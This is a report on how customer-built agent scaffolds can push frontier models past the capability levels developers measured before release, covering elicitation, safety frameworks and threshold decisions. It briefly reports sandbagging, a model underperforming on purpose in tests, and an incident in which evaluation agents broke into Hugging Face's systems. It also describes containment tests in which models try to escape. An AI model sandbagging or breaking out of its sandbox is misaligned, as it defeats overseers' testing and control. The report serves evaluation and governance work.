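# Customer-Built Agent Scaffolds and the Reliability of Developers' Capability Evaluations

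## Models, scaffolds and capability thresholds

Companies that build the largest AI models test each new one for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that usually sets levels of dangerous capability (capability thresholds) and lists the protections required once a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds.

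Companies measure a model's capabilities indirectly, by running it in software called a scaffold, giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. Once the model is on sale, customers build other scaffolds, often with longer runs and more tools, and sometimes get results that the company's testers did not. If that happens with a dangerous capability, the company may have released the model with fewer protections than its own policy required.

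### What a model does and what a scaffold adds

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to run a program, but the scaffold has to run it. The scaffold is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it take actions in sequence.

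Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, distinguishes the scaffold (the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from) from the harness (the loop that handles execution), but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The distinction doesn't affect capability thresholds, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes how its loop works. Codex assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it's a tool request, Codex runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything again. Codex repeats this until the model returns a final message, which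 can take hundreds of rounds.

Two limits apply to such a run. The context window, which comes with the model, is the most text the model can handle in a single call. When the history grows too long for it, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. The token budget, set by whoever pays for the run, is the amount of text the model may read and write over the whole task before it is stopped (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

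### One bug, two scaffolds

In a made-up example, a small calendar library has a function that adds one month to a date, and a user reports that it crashes on January 31 because there is no February 31. The agent's task is to repair the function, and the repair then has to pass tests that the agent never sees.

The first scaffold is a plain loop with a command line. The model requests a search for the function's name, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model requests the file. It then writes a patch that looks up how many days the next month has and uses the last day if the original day is too high. January 31 now gives February 28. The model replies that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool request. But the patch finds the next month by adding one to the month number, so December leads to month 13, and the function now crashes on every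 date in December. One of the hidden tests uses a December date, so the run scores zero.

The second scaffold has the same model and command line, plus a planner, a test runner and a retry rule. The planner has the model list its steps before it edits anything, and includes the list in the prompt on every round. The test runner runs the library's own tests after each edit, whether or not the model asks for them. Under the retry rule, the scaffold sends back the error message when a test fails, and the model tries again until the tests pass or the token budget runs out. The model first writes the same faulty patch as before. This time the library's December test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, and the second patch rolls over into January correctly. The hidden tests pass, though the model itself is unchanged from the first run.

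The example favors the second scaffold. A stronger model would probably have run the library's tests without prompting, since it needs only a command line to do that, and the extra machinery would only have raised the cost. A weaker model might have read the error message, failed to understand it and used up its budget on more bad patches. Scaffolding therefore doesn't improve every model's performance by a fixed amount.

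Real setups resemble both. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company ran SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests. OpenAI's internal scaffold gave the model a command line and a tool for applying patches, which is close to the plain loop. Codex also has a planning tool.

### Elicitation, and who can change what

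Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, scaffolding, tools, extra training or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. In the calendar example, the first tester recorded a zero for a task the model could do, and could not have known this from the score alone.

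METR's elicitation guidelines ask evaluators to make basic improvements first and then sort the remaining failures. "Spurious" failures can be removed by a small fix that would work on almost any task. METR's examples include a refusal, a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of token budget left. The December bug was also a spurious failure. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR places "tradeoffs" between the two. These are failures where a change would help on one kind of task and hurt on another, as when an agent checks every step and runs out of budget before it finishes. METR says evaluators should fix spurious failures or even count those runs as successes, and let real failures stand after an honest attempt to fix them. Evaluators should then declare that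 they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, and it had not done a full evaluation with this method when it wrote them. The sorting is still useful because it suggests which low scores a customer is likely to improve on.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version. That finding is limited to those tasks and to models that are now old.

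The methods require different levels of access. Anyone with access to a model can change the scaffold, which is ordinary software and largely text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if the developer offers this as a service, or if they have the weights because the developer published them or someone stole them. The developer can also continue training the model and release the result as an update. For GPT-5, OpenAI said its main reason for applying strict biological safeguards early was to be ready for later updates that might be more capable.

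If a model's weights stay secret, a tester has some grounds for disregarding fine-tuning by outsiders. METR's guidelines point out that users can still improve results through prompting and tooling, and that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever users will achieve this way. Confusing these methods also makes later score increases hard to explain. A rise in score months after release may be due to a new scaffold or an unannounced update to the model, and only a comparison that holds the model fixed can tell the two apart.

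### One threshold judgement from start to finish

A threshold judgement is a developer's decision that a model has, has not, or may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's decision about GPT-5 and cyberattacks, published in August 2025, shows every step in making such a judgement.

A capability threshold starts from a threat, such as someone using a model to break into computer systems and steal data, alter it or disable the systems. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's survey, has two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. "Critical" means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

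OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with no graphical display, common hacking tools already installed, and a harness for running commands. In this scaffold the model attempted more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or server to recover a hidden string, and five "cyber range" scenarios, which are longer attacks on an emulated network. The main measure was pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds.

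Small choices have a large effect on such a measure. ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI product, had earlier failed all 16 attempts at one of the easier range scenarios. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran 30 attempts and ChatGPT agent succeeded once. A random draw of twelve of those 30 attempts would include the single success 40% of the time. The same agent's score on that scenario could therefore rise from 0% to 40% just because OpenAI ran more attempts.

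The main GPT-5 model did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on the capture-the-flag challenges, and solved none of the range scenarios unaided. A smaller version, GPT-5 mini, did better, solving one scenario twice in 30 attempts. When OpenAI supplied hints, it also became the first model to solve the scenario that looked hardest, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that the larger model's runs were typically shorter. If so, some of the larger model's failures look spurious, and a scaffold that kept it going might have changed the result, but OpenAI doesn't report trying one.

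OpenAI then had to judge whether the scores met the threshold. It judged that the one scenario GPT-5 mini had solved unaided took little depth of skill, and that the model needed too much help with the others. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, had tested the main model on separate challenges, with 50 turns for each. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI decided that the GPT-5 models did not meet the High threshold for cyber, so the framework did not require it to add the safeguards for that level. XBOW, a security firm, soon ran GPT-5 in its own agent and disputed how much of the model's capability that testing had brought out.

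In its card, OpenAI describes the results as a lower bound and lists longer runs and different scaffolding among the things that could bring out more capability. Even if a lower bound is under a threshold, the true capability may be above it. Concluding that the model is below the threshold therefore requires another basis, such as a belief that the remaining gap is small.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability as a precaution and switched on the safeguards, according to the same card. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but thought it was close to being able to. Because the model was so near the threshold, OpenAI also ran the biological tests on a version that uses extra computation in parallel.

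By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology, and in September it judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical for cyber. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the evidence for the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an escape that ran commands on the underlying machine. It did something similar with an operating system. OpenAI slowed development while it strengthened its protections.

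Developers still judge some models to be below capability thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 threshold). It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one (CB-2). Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed that model below CB-2 too, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out Mythos 5.1. In its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the newsletter writer thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not.

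### Before release and after

Codex and Claude Code are first-party agents, meaning the developer of the model also makes the scaffold. In a third-party agent, someone else builds the scaffold around the developer's model. Hugging Face notes that some agents, such as Hermes Agent, work with almost any model. The distinction is not strict, because customers can modify some first-party agents. Codex is open source, and its users can add their own tools and instructions, so the version a customer runs may differ from any that OpenAI tested.

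Developers test before release because their policies tie release to the result. OpenAI, for example, has to find out that a model has High capability before it can hold the model back until safeguards are ready. Testing before release leaves little time. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks. SecureBio, which ran biological tests for OpenAI, worked partly with a version of the model dated July 26, and the system card came out on August 7. A great many customers can then work with the model for as long as it stays on sale.

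METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to pose the risks it had looked at, such as copying itself and escaping control, and said this would probably stay true after another improvement as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5. Testers call this kind of allowance for later progress a safety margin. METR framed its margin in terms of further development, but a better scaffold could use up some of it without any new model.

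A finding that a model is below a capability threshold with one scaffold may not hold with the next. This matters much less for findings that a model is above the threshold, because a later scaffold can't undo a result such as Astra's browser escape.

Outside testers can also have weaker scaffolds than the developer. METR's guidelines come with some baseline agents, but METR says it expects the labs to have significantly better ones, with better browsing and handling of long tasks. Developers also have advantages besides scaffolds. OpenAI tested GPT-5 partly in a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, and at a higher verbosity than it offered customers. When an outside evaluator finds that a model can't do something, the result may therefore reflect the limits of a weak agent.

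A developer's own software does not always show its model at its best, either. In biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026, teams of experts ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

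## What safety frameworks say about scaffolds in testing

A model's score depends partly on the scaffold, so a developer that promises to test for dangerous capabilities also has to decide how good a scaffold to use. METR lists full capability elicitation among the common elements of safety frameworks, meaning that developers intend to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model. Almost any developer could agree to that aim, which doesn't specify whether the test must at least match the results an attacker, the best agent builder, or an ordinary customer could get.

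Developers and regulators have used three different standards for which scaffold to test a model in, sometimes in the same paragraph. Under an attacker standard, the developer tests the model in whatever scaffold a particular kind of attacker could put together. Under a best-available standard, it uses the strongest scaffold that exists at the time of the test. Under an expected-use standard, it uses the sort of scaffold customers will probably build. The frameworks don't use these names, but the differences matter a good deal to the person running the test.

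### One model, three tests

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into the network of a mid-sized company. (The example and its numbers are made up.)

To apply the attacker standard, the developer picks an attacker, in this case a criminal group of four people who can program, know the common hacking tools and have $5,000 to spend on the model. Its testers download a free agent, add those tools, improve the prompts for two weeks and stop the runs when the $5,000 is gone. They use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because they assume the group would get around refusals. The model doesn't get into any of the ten practice networks.

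Under the best-available standard, the group's budget doesn't matter. The testers collect the strongest scaffolds they can get, including the company's own and one licensed from a security firm, run the model at its highest settings and keep the best result, in which the model gets into three networks.

For the expected-use standard, the testers ask what customers are planning. Many are software companies that want an agent to read their code every night and repair security holes. The testers build one with the source code, a test server, some passwords and a file of notes that carries over from night to night. Starting from inside, the model finds a way to take over seven of the ten networks.

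The right figure depends on the harm. If the developer is worried about outside criminals, seven is too high because they wouldn't have the source code or the passwords, though this is less clear if they can hijack a customer's agent. Zero may be too low within a month if the security firm publishes its scaffold and the criminals download it. In the same week, the developer could judge the same model to be above or below a threshold such as "can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks".

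The attacker standard isn't always the easiest to satisfy. An intelligence agency might build a better scaffold than any the developer can obtain, in which case a test with the best available scaffold would fall short of the standard. A famous general-purpose scaffold may also do worse at network attacks than a cheap specialized one, so "strongest" has to mean strongest on the task being tested.

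### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the best-available standard as a method for meeting the attacker standard. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. To approximate the high end of what attackers are likely to manage, it uses the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". It adjusts these measures to the access that attackers will have. For example, if it plans to release a model's weights, it also fine-tunes the model in testing.

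The best scaffold therefore stands in for a strong attacker. This is cautious in biology, because OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices with basic technical training, who are unlikely to have the best scaffold. It could be less cautious in cyber, because capable attackers write their own software and don't publish it. OpenAI also doesn't specify to whom a scaffold must be available. A tester could include OpenAI's own tools, anything free to download, or products that competitors sell, and the choice could change scores considerably.

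The framework contains the same caveat as the GPT-5 card, that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments. So even if OpenAI does exactly what it promises, it doesn't claim to have found the most the model can do.

Every covered model first goes through OpenAI's "scalable evaluations", automated tests with scores fixed in advance as signs that the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who review the results, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below the warning level, the group may conclude that the model isn't High and recommend nothing further. A weak scaffold in the automated tests could therefore end the inquiry before a deep dive takes place. The group is supposed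 to weigh how robust the test methods were and can order a deep dive when it has doubts, but this protects against a weak scaffold only if someone tells the group that the scaffold was weak.

Some of OpenAI's thresholds include a scaffold in their definitions. The Critical threshold for cyber concerns a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. One version of the Critical threshold for biology concerns a model connected to tools and laboratory equipment. Even a very poor score from the model alone can't show that it falls short of these thresholds. OpenAI used the same idea when it rated GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating describes Astra in a good scaffold, and a customer with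 fewer tools may never see such results.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has changed its wording on elicitation several times, making it less specific each time. Its first policy, from September 2023, included numbers, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods may go out of date when new research appears.

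Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, based its testing standard on what realistic attackers could do with a model. To place a model below a threshold, Anthropic had to show that its researchers, given enough resources to extrapolate to such attackers, couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic assumed that attackers might get past the model's safety training or steal its weights, so it tested versions without that training. It would "consider" what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

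Anthropic thus committed to doing some fine-tuning but only to considering scaffolding, although scaffolding is the part that any customer can change. OpenAI, by contrast, commits to testing with the best scaffolds and mentions fine-tuning as something to do if outsiders will get the weights. A developer could follow either policy and still miss a gain that the other would have led it to look for.

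Version 2.2 also limited how strong an attacker Anthropic had to consider. Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. The policy defined "widely accessible" as within reach of a moderately resourced group, which excludes techniques that need confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. A private scaffold that took a security firm a year to build would probably fall outside this definition until the firm published it, so the limit depends on what outsiders publish.

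In return, the policy required Anthropic to show that the model hadn't passed the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had, and add the protections. Doubt about whether the testers had tried hard enough would then lead to more safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Section 3 of version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, covers the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The section contains no requirement on elicitation. Anthropic no longer has to show that researchers can't elicit a capability, and the policy no longer sets a minimum amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic commits to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publishing the evaluations and their results. It will also discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold.

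Anthropic's policy still describes attackers, but now does so in the thresholds themselves, in one case more precisely than before. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A tester can work out from this roughly what sort of scaffold such a team might build, but Anthropic no longer commits its testers to building it.

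There is a reasonable argument for the change. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail ahead of time which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A 2023 rule about a percentage of compute would be a poor guide to testing a model that runs for days with dozens of tools. Satisfying an old rule may also take up time that testers could use to look for the capability.

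An outsider could have compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy with a system card to see whether Anthropic had done the fine-tuning. Version 3.4 offers much less to compare. About once a year Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy now has few procedures on elicitation to review. The outside review of Risk Reports is probably a better check. Reviewers have to know how capability evaluations can mislead, and they assess the strength of the report's reasoning, so a good reviewer could object to a weak scaffold. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only in certain cases, mainly when a report covers models able to automate AI research and Anthropic withholds a lot of it from the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of Anthropic, can also request one.

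Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents. Any firmer rules on elicitation would now have to come from those documents or from the law.

### Customers' use, and the European Code

OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's concentrate on attackers and say little about ordinary customers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to an expected-use standard because it aims to assess systems "that will likely be produced with the model". This wording would cover a security firm's agent or a company's nightly code checker, whether or not anyone intends harm.

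The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, combines all three standards. According to a summary of Appendix 3.2 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must match both what potential misusers could do and the context in which people will use the model. The examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering, the amount of computation per task and rate limits, which cap how often a user can call a model.

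Read strictly, the Code is the most demanding of these texts. In the network example, a signatory could not test only with the criminal group's free agent, because that isn't state of the art, or only with the licensed scaffold, because many customers will give the model their source code. It would have to run at least two of the three tests and possibly all of them. The Code also calls for methods that minimize deception by the model during testing. A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a better scaffold does not prevent that. To address sandbagging, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

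"State of the art" has the same weakness as "best presently-available", though. Security firms keep their strongest scaffolds private, so a developer that surveys only published work will unknowingly set the standard too low.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the safety and security framework that the Code calls for. In it, OpenAI repeats that it treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound, and it lists progress in scaffolding as a source of uncertainty. OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations, but when it explains how it decides which risks to accept, it doesn't specify the best available scaffolds or say that tests should match customers' use. The full document may go further than this summary, and OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework also continues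 to apply.

The governance framework's middle cyber tier closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, but it specifies substantial help to "small organizations". The High threshold doesn't mention any particular attacker. Testers who want to apply an attacker standard therefore have a group size to start from, but no budget or skill level.

In the same document, OpenAI writes that a low score on some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. That makes sense for an easy test, which any dangerous model ought to pass. It also makes the scaffold more important, because a model that fails an easy test due to poor software will appear to be below the threshold even if it isn't.

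### Isolation and realistic testing

OpenAI began changing its safety process in the summer of 2026. In July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would evolve its Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and the isolation of models during training, and it announced no new wording on scaffolds. When it rated Astra two weeks later, it still used the Critical threshold from the 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, mentions work on a new framework for structured safety arguments, meant to come before any further frontier training of a certain kind.

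These changes could still affect elicitation. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In mid-August it said that some Astra training and evaluations met its new security requirements but that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was training and testing research-stage models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

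The safety reason for this is obvious, given what happened in July. But many customers' agents have live internet access and can look up a newly published flaw, download a tool or read a forum post about the software they are attacking. A test inside a sealed cluster must omit or imitate these resources, so it falls somewhat short of both an expected-use standard and a realistic attacker. The internet may add little when a model is looking for flaws in source code it already has, but it could add a lot in a long attack on an unfamiliar company. OpenAI can narrow the gap by stocking the sandbox with documents and tools in advance. It also reviews models again before internal and external deployment, when they have wider access.

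OpenAI does use strong multi-agent setups for one kind of test. It has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. These tests target OpenAI's containment, so the results are more relevant to safeguards than to thresholds. Still, they show that OpenAI can have several models work together over a long period when it wants to know the worst they can do.

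### What developers report doing

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reported practices with Appendix 3.2 of the Code and found elicitation methods in the reports of three developers.

| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts or computation | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five tries in a virology test; extended reasoning | Twelve tries in cyber tests; several runs on software and machine-learning tasks | 10 to 50 tries in cyber tests; 50 retries in tests of deception; set run times for machine-learning research |
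| Scaffolding | Resets and automatic summaries in a cyber test | Applied where relevant, tests not specified | Cyber, machine-learning research and deception tests, including reflection loops |
| Tools | Code editor and command line in cyber tests; tools and agent harnesses in weapons-related tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Prompting | Revised after a study of failures in weapons-related tests | Applied where relevant, tests not specified | Weapons-related and cyber tests |
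| Version that doesn't refuse | Weapons-related tests | Applied where relevant, tests not specified | Not listed |

The entry for the other five is "Not Mentioned": Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max). These companies may have done elicitation, since a developer can test thoroughly and publish little, but outsiders have no information to judge by. The omission matters most for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because their developers released the weights and outsiders can fine-tune them.

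The three that do report methods vary a lot in how much detail they give. Anthropic mentions particular functions of its scaffold, such as automatic summaries of an agent's history. Google DeepMind gives run times for its machine-learning research tasks, either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, which both total about 32 hours. A model that tends to get stuck early would do better with many short runs, and one that makes steady progress with fewer long ones. These details let a reader judge whether a different time budget might have changed a score. OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists scaffolding and prompting among its techniques but doesn't identify the tests that used them.

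None of this is enough to tell which of the three standards a developer met. "Tool use in cyber tests" could describe a bare command line or the best hacking agent available. To check an attacker standard, a reader would need to know which attacker the testers had in mind and what budget they gave it. To check a best-available standard, the reader would need scores for the same model in several scaffolds. To check an expected-use standard, the reader would need a description of the products customers are building. A list of methods shows that the testers made an effort, but not how much better someone else might do.

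The comparison is also limited to models from 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger ones.

Developers can fall short of their own standards even on simple points. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N, in which testers run a task several times and keep the best result, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Both take little effort and were well known by then. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said that it had begun tracking such gaps systematically. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams wanted more time to refine their elicitation, so it lengthened the interval between rounds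 to reduce the need to rush.

That episode supports having specific written requirements. Anthropic could identify the missing techniques as a shortfall because it had a written policy to compare its testing against, and it published the result, which few companies do. Under version 3.4, the same omission might not count as a breach. Anthropic could still report it, and an outside reviewer might notice it, but neither could cite a clause that it violated.

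A developer that published its best hacking scaffold would give attackers access to it and might lose a commercial advantage. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each category of risk, but it reserves the right to redact details for safety or to protect intellectual property. A strong scaffold could qualify on both grounds. A developer could avoid most of the danger by publishing a description without the code. The description could cover which tools the agent had, how long it ran, how many attempts it got, how many scaffolds the testers tried and how much the scores varied. The variation would be the most useful detail, because if five quite different scaffolds all scored about the same, a sixth one built by a customer is less likely to produce a surprising score.

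## Why a scaffold changes results, and what a test score can prove

The chance that a customer's scaffold will beat the five a developer has already tried depends on how scaffolds raise scores. They do so by giving the model tools it can use well, managing a long history, splitting work among helpers, checking results, retrying and allowing longer runs. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gains from checking and retrying can get and where they stop.

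### Tools, long histories and helpers

A model learns about the system it is working on only through the text its tools return. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, use a web browser and Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web traffic. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that both are hard for a language model to operate. Their firm, XBOW, therefore built tools whose input and output suit a model. They don't report how much these tools alone contributed to the results.

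Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of contribution for programming in *Beyond the Model*. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a bare scaffold in which the model works through a command line, and added one component at a time. They tested on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that each require the agent to write a whole program from scratch. Adding four dedicated tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised the score of Qwen3.7-Max by 4.6 percentage points and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 3.5. The models could already do all four things from the command line, so the gain came from making them easier to do. This makes it hard to judge a scaffold by its list of features. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, concludes that interface design matters more than the number of features, and that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen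 tools can do nearly as well as a full framework.

Over a long run, tool output piles up and fills the context window. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts context management among the parts every agent needs, because useful information otherwise gets lost in the history. But shortening the history loses information too. When Hu and colleagues switched on compression, Qwen read 54% less text and DeepSeek 77% less, and their scores fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues think the compressed history left out requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. METR classes the difficulty of compressing a long task as a "real" failure, meaning one without an obvious fix. But it notes that some real failures come from a lack of scaffolding that would take a lot of work to build, and a customer with one product and a year to work on it may build that scaffolding.

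XBOW also divides the work among agents that specialize in different classes of vulnerability, with a coordinator that sets priorities and tracks their information about the target. The division has to fit the task. Hu and colleagues tried five general roles, such as architecture design and defect repair, and scores fell. Three benchmark-specific helpers, used to study the original program's behavior, compare outputs and review the submission, raised scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, more than any other single component.

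The helpers seem to work by correcting how much the agent explores. In one task, the bare agent ran the original program 133 times to see what it did, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the helpers on, the agent ran the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the bare agent ran the program only 3 times and passed 62%, while the agent with the full scaffold ran it 45 times and passed 75%. A developer that uses one general scaffold to test for many different dangers won't get much of this benefit, whereas a security firm or an attacker knows in advance what kind of task the helpers are for.

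### Checking the work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. The researchers compared 17 ways of adding checks, using seven models on subsets of SWE-bench Verified and of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Sending the agent back to recheck its own work raised the average Terminal-Bench score by at most 6 points, and the designs that rejected the agent's finished work cost 60% to 76% more than the baseline. Giving the work to a separate critic model that started with a fresh context raised the score by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more than the baseline.

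In one task the agent rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and its version passed its own tests. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that Python wrote a minus sign where the COBOL format has none, and the agent then fixed the error. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that agents' final checks against criteria they built themselves often miss real errors, probably because an agent that writes its own tests tends to leave out the cases it overlooked when writing the code. Checks can also cause failures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent asked to recheck a deployment pushed test files to the live branches, left them there and failed a task that it had passed without the check.

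Checking becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every step must go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.9^20 of the time, or 12%. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A scaffold can raise the per-step rate from 90% to 98% without changing the model, by catching about nine in ten of the wrong steps and giving the model one more try at each. This takes about 22 steps per run. A scaffold that checks only the final result and starts again from the beginning would need five complete runs, or 100 steps, to reach a 48% chance of success.

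The calculation assumes that an error in one step does not affect the next. However, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that when an agent left the usual path to a solution, its next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. A check is therefore most useful immediately after the first mistake.

### Trying again

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. A tester who makes one attempt will therefore probably record a failure on a task that a customer with 20 attempts and a reliable checker will probably complete. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gains on real software bugs. A model that fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt fixed 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

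The 64% figure depends on several conditions. The table shows how the chance of success changes when they don't hold, in made-up cases where the first attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average.

| Conditions | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard tasks, independent attempts, reliable checker | 64% | 99% |
| The model can't do half the tasks at all and succeeds 10% of the time on the rest | 44% | 50% |
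| The checker also accepts 1 wrong answer in 20, and the scaffold submits an accepted answer at random | 45% | 51% |
| Failed attempts stay in the context and cut the chance of each later attempt to 2% | 35% | 87% |

Uneven difficulty makes a large difference to how much repeated tries help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small model that solves a math problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

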